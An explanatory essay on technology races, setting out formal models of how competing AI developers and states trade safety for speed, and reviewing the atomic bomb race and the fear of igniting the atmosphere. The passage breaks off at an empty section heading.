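# Whether technology races end with one winner, and how the expected ending affects safety

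## How technology races can end, and why the ending affects care

A technology race is a competition in which each party gains by developing a technology ahead of the others. The parties can be firms, laboratories or governments, and the technology can be a weapon, an airliner, a way of recording television or a computer program. Economists began to model such races around 1980, mostly to find out how much firms would spend on research when the first to succeed gets the patent. Some more recent work is about danger. Testing a new technology and releasing it in stages both take time, and a racer who spends that time may lose.

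A developer's safety level is how much care it takes, which usually slows it down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race can lower safety levels. If one company shortens its testing to move faster, it improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to shorten their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products.

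How much a race reduces care depends on whether the competitors expect anyone to win and, if so, what they expect to happen afterward. A laboratory that expects to be shut out for good if it comes second will probably be less willing to spend a month on testing than one that expects another chance next year.

### Three questions about an ending

The term "winner-takes-all" combines three features of a race that can vary separately: whether there is a final prize, how much a small lead determines who wins it, and what the other competitors are left with.

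The race to the Moon had a final prize. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) contrast it with the competition over artificial intelligence between the United States and China, where they see no such prize because military capabilities keep accumulating and what one country learns soon leaks to the other. In an open-ended race like this, profit or power depends at every moment on who is ahead. The US government took the opposite view in its 2025 AI plan, citing the space race as the precedent. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), expects the competitors to be "constantly racing". Jensen Huang also rejected the idea of an endpoint in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), though he runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the competitors and benefits from a race that continues.

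A developer's care depends on how it believes the race will end. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea spread in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT that whoever first built human-level AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. Fear of a rival gaining such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, even if no such advantage were possible, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

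Even if a race has a final prize, the developer slightly ahead may not win it. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In a fully decisive race, the best performer always wins, however small its lead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a much less decisive race, in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to its performance, so a developer who does 10 percent better than its only rival wins about 52 percent of the time. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft of an article published in 2024, Emery, Park and Trager varied decisiveness and kept the rest of the race the same. Under most of the values they tried, a more decisive race was at least as dangerous as a less decisive one, because cutting corners on safety improves a developer's chance of winning more when a small lead counts for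 more.

Races also differ in how the losers fare. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, measure this on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call the winner's advantage. At 1, the race is winner-takes-all. At 0.2, the loser still gets 80 percent of what the winner gets, provided no disaster happens. The scale combines the benefits that spill over to the loser with the hostility between the parties, but it can help to separate the two. A country might share in a rival's medical discoveries and still hate that the rival made them. This hostility is enmity, or how much worse a competitor finds a rival's success than its own. In the paper's model of two states deciding whether to build superintelligence, a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

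Open-ended races always leave somebody behind, so the losers' position matters in them too. Furman compares these races to making cars that go faster every year. For most drivers, a car that goes 100 miles an hour is as good as one that goes 500, so the firm in second place can do quite well. In cybersecurity and espionage, Furman adds, the second best may not work. The same open-ended race can therefore be mild for the losers in one market and harsh in another.

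### One technology or one firm

A race can produce a winning design without producing a winning company. Google's researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The design became standard across the industry while firms kept competing for the lead. Even when a technology reaches lock-in, meaning it stays dominant because so many people already use it, a dozen firms may still sell it.

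One firm can also stay in front through several generations of a product, even though each generation replaces the last. Askell and her co-authors note that open-ended research races tend to become this kind of monopoly. This is usually called entrenched leadership, and it lasts because the competitor that is behind no longer finds it worth trying to catch up. They add that the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. So a race with no final prize may still settle on one winner, and may become safer when it does, but it leaves a monopolist.

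### A skipped test

The effect of the ending on care comes out most clearly in numbers. These are invented. Two developers are level, and each must decide whether to run a last round of tests. If both run them, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. A developer who skips the tests while the other runs them wins with a chance of 60 percent, and the chance of disaster rises to 8 percent. Winning is worth 100 and disaster is worth 0. What a developer can expect to get is then

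(1 − chance of disaster) × (chance of winning × 100 + chance of losing × value of losing).

If losing is worth 0, testing yields 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 and skipping yields 0.92 × 60 = 55.2, so skipping is better. If losing is worth 80, testing yields 0.95 × (50 + 40) = 85.5 and skipping yields 0.92 × (60 + 32) = 84.64, so testing is slightly better. The technology and its dangers are the same in both cases. Testing becomes the better choice when losing is worth more than about 72.

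When the loser of a race gets more, a developer has less to gain from raising its chance of winning. If the winner gets 100, ten more percentage points are worth 10 when the loser gets nothing, but only 2 when the loser gets 80. The developer also has more to lose in a disaster, because it would otherwise have received something even if it lost the race.

Decisiveness also affects the calculation. If skipping the tests raised the chance of winning only to 51 percent, skipping would yield 46.9 even with losing worth 0, and the developer would test. The severity of the disaster matters too. The example treats a disaster as no worse than losing a winner-takes-all race, which is a strange assumption about catastrophes. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning. In the original example with losing worth 0, it must do so by a wide margin, since testing becomes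 the better choice only once the disaster is worth less than about −257.

The example so far has assumed that the rival always tests. If both developers can choose whether to test, and a second skipped test adds another three percentage points of risk, the total risk when both skip is 11 percent.

| | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 47.5 each | 85.5 each |
| One skips, one tests | 55.2 to the one who skips, 36.8 to the one who tests | 84.64 to the one who skips, 80.96 to the one who tests |
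| Both skip | 44.5 each | 80.1 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. When losing is worth 0, the only equilibrium is that both players skip testing, although both would do better if both tested. When losing is worth 80, the only equilibrium is that both test.

A game can also have more than one equilibrium. This happens if losing is still worth 80 but the second skipped test adds one point of risk instead of three, perhaps because a single careless developer already creates most of the danger. If both skip, each now gets 81.9, and a developer who switches to testing while the other still skips gets 80.96. Both skipping is then an equilibrium, and so is both testing. Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

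### Private and shared harm

The disaster in the example ruins both developers, whoever causes it, so the chance of it is a shared hazard. Harm is private when it falls on the party that took the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which harm is private, but only the winner can suffer it. The company with the most progress wins a prize of 100, then faces a risk of a setback that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. A company that finishes behind keeps what it earned during the race, however reckless it was.

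Most real harm falls partly on a product's buyers and partly on other people. Askell and colleagues use the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers both its buyers and pedestrians. Lost customers, lawsuits and regulation make the manufacturer bear part of the harm to pedestrians, and the authors think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also want to be quick, do not compete by cutting safety to nothing. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

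Shared hazard creates a similar gap. When losing is worth 0, a developer that skips its tests gains 7.7 and its rival loses 10.7, a loss the first developer does not count. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates this effect, in which each laboratory bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds, from the contest for the prize. But a shared hazard also gives every competitor a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. When harm is purely private, a rival's carelessness hurts only the rival and may even help its competitors.

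### Races that take time

Skipping a test is a single decision, but most races last for years. Three more ideas deal with time, and a fourth deals with what the racers remember.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent, rather than 12, because the disaster can happen only once. The same rate over ten years gives about 70 percent. In an open-ended race, then, even a small hazard makes disaster nearly certain over time unless somebody lowers it.

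Discounting means counting a gain for less the later it comes. Gan assumes a rate of 0.25 percent a month, at which 100 due in ten years is worth about 74 today. The hazard of a disaster lowers the value of future profits in the same way, because nobody collects them after a disaster. With an added hazard of 1 percent a month, the 100 is worth about 22. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) value a race with no last prize by adding up each firm's profits over time, discounted and weighted by the probability that no disaster has yet occurred.

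Backward induction, as Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define it in *Game Theory*, solves a game by finding the best choice at the last move, taking that as given, finding the best choice at the move before, and so on back to the start. Suppose the developers in the skipped-test example, with losing worth 0, race for a new prize of 100 in each of twenty rounds, starting level each time, and a disaster ends everything, including the remaining rounds. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both skip the test. One round earlier, the future is worth 44.5 to each, which is too little to change their choice. With nine rounds still to come, it is worth about 263, and the expected loss from three extra percentage points of risk exceeds the expected gain from a better chance of winning. Both developers therefore test in rounds one to eleven and skip in rounds twelve to twenty.

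Players can reason backward from the end of a race only if they all know in advance which round will be the last. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the race ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of stopping after each further round, so the players could not reason this way.

Game theorists call a strategy Markov if it depends only on the current state of the race and not on how the race got there. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the state is how capable each firm's technology is and how far safety research has come. "Slow down when we are level" is a Markov strategy, but "Slow down as long as you have never broken your word" is not, because it depends on past behavior.

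### The kinds of case

Some races have one prize. The clearest example is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model, in which the first to finish takes the prize. The wartime race for the atomic bomb seemed to have one prize while it lasted, but it led straight into an arms race with no finish. Buyers decided how the races in video recorders and desktop software ended. Some research races have many prizes, and airliner makers have to keep selling after one of their aircraft crashes. Short races differ from long ones, above all for a racer who has fallen behind. The AI cases include three laboratories competing for one prize, firms that share a hazard and race with no end point, the possibility that one developer pulls away for good, and developers' promises about what they will do when a rival is close.

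## One prize for the first to finish

The simplest kind of race has one finish line and one prize, and each competitor makes a single decision before the start. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The mathematics would fit any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first, and many later models build on the paper's model.

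Each team has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the top score wins and builds the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

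A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random, independent of the others', and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The larger µ is, the more ability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest if the weakest takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all. When µ is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of ability.

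What the teams do in equilibrium depends on what they know about each other, and Armstrong and his co-authors solve their model of the race under three assumptions about this knowledge.

### When nobody knows any team's capability

In the first case, the teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the position of AI researchers. A research group knows its staff and budget, but it doesn't know how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it, so it can't tell how capable it is.

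All n teams are then in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

A team that raises its score by ε overtakes any rival that was ahead by less than that. The chance that this turns a loss into a win is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ.

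The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, a capability range of 1 and enmity 1, each team sets its safety at 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the danger disappears. With five teams at enmity 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Extra teams increase the danger because a team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins, which happens in one race in five, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same.

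### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability x can adjust its safety to it. In equilibrium stronger teams still end up with higher scores, so the strongest team always wins. The same balance of gain and cost gives

s(x) = x / (1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 if that is smaller.

Weak teams take the fewest precautions. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its carelessness, and it might as well gamble.

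With two teams, a range of 1 and enmity of 1, the formula becomes s(x) = x/2. The winner's capability is the larger of two random draws, which averages 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))), as long as µ is no greater than 1 + e(n − 1).

The strongest possible team in this example chooses a safety level of 1/2, the same level every team chose when nobody knew anything. All the others choose less, so knowledge has made no team more careful, not even the one that can be sure of winning. This happens because the scores are now closer together. A team of capability x uses half of it for safety and scores x/2, so scores that used to spread over a range of 1 now spread over a range of 1/2. A small cut in safety therefore moves a team past twice as many rivals as before, which doubles the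 incentive to make it.

### When everyone knows everyone's capability

When the teams have full knowledge, how careful the leading team is depends on the gap ∆ between it and the second-best team. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake it.

If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below s − ∆. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It holds back as long as s − ∆ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ ∆/e. So the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e, or full safety if its lead ∆ is at least as large as the enmity e.

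At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten. If the top two are tied, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

The overall risk is the average over all possible gaps. With a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams are on average 1/3 apart, and the risk is 2/3. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is 1/6, and the risk is 5/6.

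| Chance of disaster, capability range 1 | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

### Why knowing more can be worse

The first column is the safest in every row, and Armstrong and his co-authors find that this holds generally. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level that suits its average situation. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind drops its precautions. Some teams also learn that they are safely ahead and become more careful, but not by enough to offset the risks the others take.

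Whether a race is safer when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on the capability range. At enmity 0.5 and range 1, full knowledge is safer. The leader is more than 0.5 ahead in a quarter of the possible pairings, and in those it takes every precaution. With private knowledge, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67, where 1 means every precaution, because it can't tell whether its rival is weak.

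The order reverses when ability matters more. For two teams at enmity 1 and a range µ of 4, the formulas give a risk of 0 when nobody knows anything, 8 percent with private knowledge and 23 percent with full knowledge. With private knowledge, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that falls as 1/µⁿ. With full knowledge, even a strong leader takes risks if one rival is close, and the chance of a close rival falls only as 1/µ.

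A similar argument produces an exception to the rule that more competitors mean more danger. The rule always holds when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows them all. But when each team knows only its own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and a capability range of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

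It's hard to know how to apply these results. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, reducing enmity through joint projects, and steering research towards approaches where recklessness gives little advantage. They also suggest that teams keep their capabilities secret where capability or enmity is high, but they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### When the better team can lose

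In this model the team with the top score always wins, however small its lead, so two evenly matched teams give up all their precautions. This is a strong assumption for research, where luck matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes it. The article is the finished version of the 2022 draft whose finding on decisiveness was discussed earlier.

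They keep the scores and payoffs for a race between two states and replace certain victory with a chance:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

Here m is decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 20. The authors expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one.

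The curve is a logistic function, which economists use in many kinds of contest. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with the older assumption that success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Under the ratio rule, peace can't last, because when neither side spends anything each has half the prize, and the smallest effort by one side wins it all. Under the logistic rule, success depends on the difference between the efforts, so a small effort brings only a small gain, and both sides may prefer to spend nothing.

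*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, also describes how the curve arises if each contestant's performance is its effort plus a random shock of a particular kind, and the better performance wins. When m is low, luck outweighs effort, and as m falls to zero the contest becomes a lottery. As m grows without limit, the highest effort wins for certain.

When m is close to zero, cutting corners gains a state almost nothing, so both states take every precaution. As m grows without limit, the solution of Emery-Xu and colleagues becomes Armstrong's solution for full knowledge, in which the leader chooses ∆/e and the laggard chooses (1 − e) × ∆/e.

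Between the limits there is generally no neat formula, but there is one for two states that know they are level. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. That is worth se × mε/4, and the cost is ε/2, because it wins half the time. Setting the two equal gives

s = 2/(me), or 1 if that is smaller.

At enmity 1, evenly matched states take every precaution as long as m is 2 or less. Their safety drops to 0.4 at m = 5 and 0.2 at m = 10, and it approaches zero as m grows further. Armstrong's result that disaster is certain between evenly matched rivals is the limiting case.

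More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness (unless risk is zero) when states know no one's capability or only their own. When states know every competitor's capability, they prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one decided by pure luck. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once the decisiveness parameter m goes above 20.

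When luck plays some part, a careless laggard sometimes wins. For two states at enmity 1 with a known gap of 0.5, if the top score always wins, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. With m = 10, which leaves some room for luck, the leader chooses about 0.49, the laggard chooses 0.13 and wins one race in five, and the total risk is 58 percent. Some luck makes the race more dangerous for states this far apart, but safer for level states.

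### When public knowledge helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared private and public knowledge in an example with enmity 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44. They apparently chose these values so that Armstrong's formulas would give the same risk, about 49 percent, in both cases, which means any difference must come from decisiveness. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

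Public knowledge is dangerous mainly because close rivals learn that they are close. That danger falls quickly when luck affects the outcome. Two evenly matched states at enmity 0.9 take no precautions in the limit, where luck plays no part, but their safety is 0.22 at m = 10, 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.74 at m = 3. With private knowledge, the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind and gamble. These states become careful much more slowly as decisiveness falls. Below the crossing point, it is better for a laggard to know it is far behind and stop competing.

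This suggests that disclosure is good for safety while a field is new and progress is hard to predict, and bad when the finish is in sight. But nobody can measure m. The paper's estimate is based on how certain the participants sounded about the pace of progress, which is a rough guide, since people in a race often sound more certain than they are. Hype can do harm without any change in the technology, because states that wrongly believe a race is decisive cut the same corners as states in a race that is.

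The article illustrates the theory with four cases, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a small or large gap. I find two of them less convincing than the others.

The two better examples are the space race and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States did not treat its satellite program as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried to launch its own satellite, and succeeded in January 1958. The gap was small, but it set off a race once it became public. Under the treaty, most countries can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and even those with the technical means to build a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil, have stayed out of the race.

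The missile race of the late 1950s is the example of a large gap with private knowledge. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. But it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so a mistaken belief that it was behind can't explain the buildup after 1961. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, is the example of a small gap, an odd choice because it was far behind the superpowers. The four cases also can't test the theory, because they were chosen to fit its four categories.

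### If a disaster is worse than losing

A disaster is worth 0 in both models. At enmity 1, a team also values a rival's safe win at 0, so it considers a disaster no worse than coming second, even though the disaster could be human extinction. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a team with enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they don't analyze that case.

If a disaster is worth −D, the expected loss from a small cut in safety is 1 + D times as large, and the equilibrium when nobody knows any team's capability becomes s = µ(1 + D)/(en). For two teams at enmity 1 and range 1, a D of 1 is enough for full safety. The 50 percent risk in the table therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster is no worse than losing.

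With full knowledge and certain victory, the leader's safety becomes (1 + D) × ∆/e. This is still zero for level rivals, however terrible the disaster, because each can win outright by being very slightly less careful than the other, and each step adds only a tiny risk. If luck plays a part, fear of disaster makes level rivals careful again. They choose a safety level of 2(1 + D)/(me), so at enmity 1 and m = 10 they take every precaution once D reaches 4.

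Roussel and colleagues include the larger loss in a model where two states can only race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster, or pause, and where the chance of winning is logistic. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with luck set to match a decisiveness of 10, their formulas make pausing worthwhile when the rival also pauses if the loss from a disaster is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the rival races, the loss has to be about 8.9 times that value before pausing alone is worthwhile. The paper calls the situation between those two thresholds Trust.

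*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a winner-takes-all race to human-level AI. It treats the catastrophe as a shared hazard, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival move first. The disagreement seems to depend on whether holding back makes the disaster less likely or only changes who causes it. A pause reduces the risk in Roussel's model, but it may not do so for a developer that expects its rival to go ahead just as recklessly.

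Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

### One choice and one finish

The teams all choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues defend the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. But in such a process, teams could also respond to restraint with restraint, or threaten to speed up if a rival does, and a model with a single choice excludes both responses.

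Ignorance about capabilities is safest when teams choose once, but it may be dangerous when they can respond to each other and need to check what the others are doing. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing firms to sustain pacing, which means holding capability to the speed at which safety work advances. A firm can't respond to a breach it can't see, and in Fudenberg and Koh, firms see each other's internal capabilities only after a lag.

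*Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the private-knowledge race, by contrast, weak teams are always the most reckless. People in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they were behind.

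Decisiveness also changes during a real race. It probably rises as the remaining problems become clearer, and a team that could revise its precautions would then cut them as the finish approached. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold decisiveness (m) fixed and acknowledge this as a limitation of their model.

Assuming a single finish also hides the danger from a careless loser, who harms nobody if only the winner ever tests or uses the technology. In practice, several competitors may run dangerous tests before anyone wins, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a loser might go on to build the technology anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. When it counts for half, nobody knows any team's capability, and the top score always wins, two states at enmity 1 and range 1 cut their safety from 1/2 to 1/4, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. Each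 state takes fewer precautions because it shares their benefit with a rival whose success it hates.

### What second place is worth

The loser's payoff of 1 − e combines spillovers and hostility in a single number, as the winner's advantage does in Roussel's model. Competitors also earn nothing during the race, whereas firms in some models from 2026 earn profits while they compete.

Competitors can agree to change what second place is worth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's race model a pledge by every firm to give away a share of the prize if it wins. The losers mind the winner's success less when part of the prize goes to causes they care about, so the pledge works like lower enmity.

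Suppose two firms at enmity 1 each pledge half the prize, and value the donated half at 80 percent of what they would get from keeping it. Under the formulas of Bova and colleagues, their effective enmity is then 0.56. With a range of 1 and nobody's capability known, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59, even though the winner gives half the prize away, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

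Full knowledge weakens the effect because close rivals still tempt each other to take risks, but the risk falls from 67 to 45 percent even so. The effect also depends on the winner keeping its pledge. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce it.

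## The race for the atomic bomb and the arms race after it

The models in the last section predict that competitors will take less care if they expect a single prize for finishing first. The race for the atomic bomb is the best-documented real case for comparison. From 1942, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, thought Germany might finish first. But they had no serious rival, and they tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one four years later, and the competition continued for decades with no clear end point.

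### Why the bomb looked like a single prize

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes more than one other to split. With too little uranium or plutonium the reaction dies out, so a nearly complete program still has no weapon. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls nuclear weapons a binary technology, which a country either has or lacks. When the United States invented the stealth bomber, its rivals had planes that were slightly less stealthy, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary bombs. Alexander finds no such winner in the history of electricity or the car, which made Edison and Ford rich but are now in every developed country.

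Alexander adds that America's enemies soon had the bomb too, though the brief American monopoly was enough to win the war. A country can get its first bomb only once, but it can keep building more bombs, making them more powerful and delivering them faster. The superpowers competed on all three after 1949.

### What fear of a German bomb did

A German chemist, Otto Hahn, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But the American program began slowly. It spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

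Fear of Germany helped bring about the change. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the memo on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German program. Compton assumed that German physicists were as capable and well informed as his own, an assumption that also supported the faster program he wanted.

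Germany turned down a crash program at about the same time. Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons: the work would take three or four years, too long to affect the war; Germany was short of materials and labor; and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would stay under control. The last reason comes from the later recollections of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Wellerstein mentions only the enormous effort required and the German belief that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

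So the United States was far ahead but did not know it. In Armstrong's race model, a leader may hurry just because it does not know it is ahead.

The project's managers hurried largely by spending money, pursuing every promising way of making a bomb at once. The uranium and plutonium bombs needed very different methods, yet they were ready within three days of each other. Ord thinks the managers were shorter of time than of money. In the race models, a competitor can go faster only by dropping precautions, but one that can pay for speed has less need to drop them.

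Emery-Xu and colleagues see the atomic bomb project as a case of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, spending had risen sharply and, in their account, safety got a smaller share of it. As evidence that people were more careful at the start, they note that physicists kept publishing their results on fission. But publication shows only that the physicists were not yet racing. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, considered publishing dangerous and tried to stop it.

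### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

The gravest safety question arose in the summer of 1942, before most of the money was spent. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was leading a group of physicists in studying a bomb in which a fission explosion would set off fusion in hydrogen fuel. Edward Teller, one of the group, noticed that such an explosion would be hotter than anything yet seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

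Oppenheimer told Compton that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humankind. He thought such a disaster would be far worse than losing the race, and in the race models that view usually makes competitors more careful.

The physicists did the calculations immediately. According to Ord, the results convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible and had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues write instead that Teller privately urged the government to delay, and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. There is a little evidence of lasting worry. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire, but he also wrote that people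 had been joking about that possibility a few minutes earlier. Wellerstein, who quotes Conant in another article on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, finds it hard to say how seriously anyone took the danger.

The best-known version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, after the test. Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which Wellerstein has not seen. In LA-602, the three compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would radiate away. Where a number was uncertain, they used the value that made a runaway reaction more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react with each other far more readily than neutrons had reacted with nitrogen in experiments.

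Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to the report's summary, part of which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce the temperatures at which the margin became uncomfortably small. The physicists calculated that such a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and that another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction even then. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and the experiments behind it were inadequate. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out the danger, finding that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

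Ord praises the scientists for taking the question seriously but criticizes how they checked the answer. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and scientists who wanted the bomb for their country had a motive to find it safe. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently and another could have argued against going ahead.

The lack of outside review continued after the race with Germany ended. Early in 1946, when no other country had a bomb, the United States was preparing its first underwater test. The physicist Percy Bridgman worried in a letter that the test might ignite the water, and called the case for taking even a slight risk of this "exceedingly weak". Officials forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, but Wellerstein could not establish that it changed anything.

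### When the German threat disappeared

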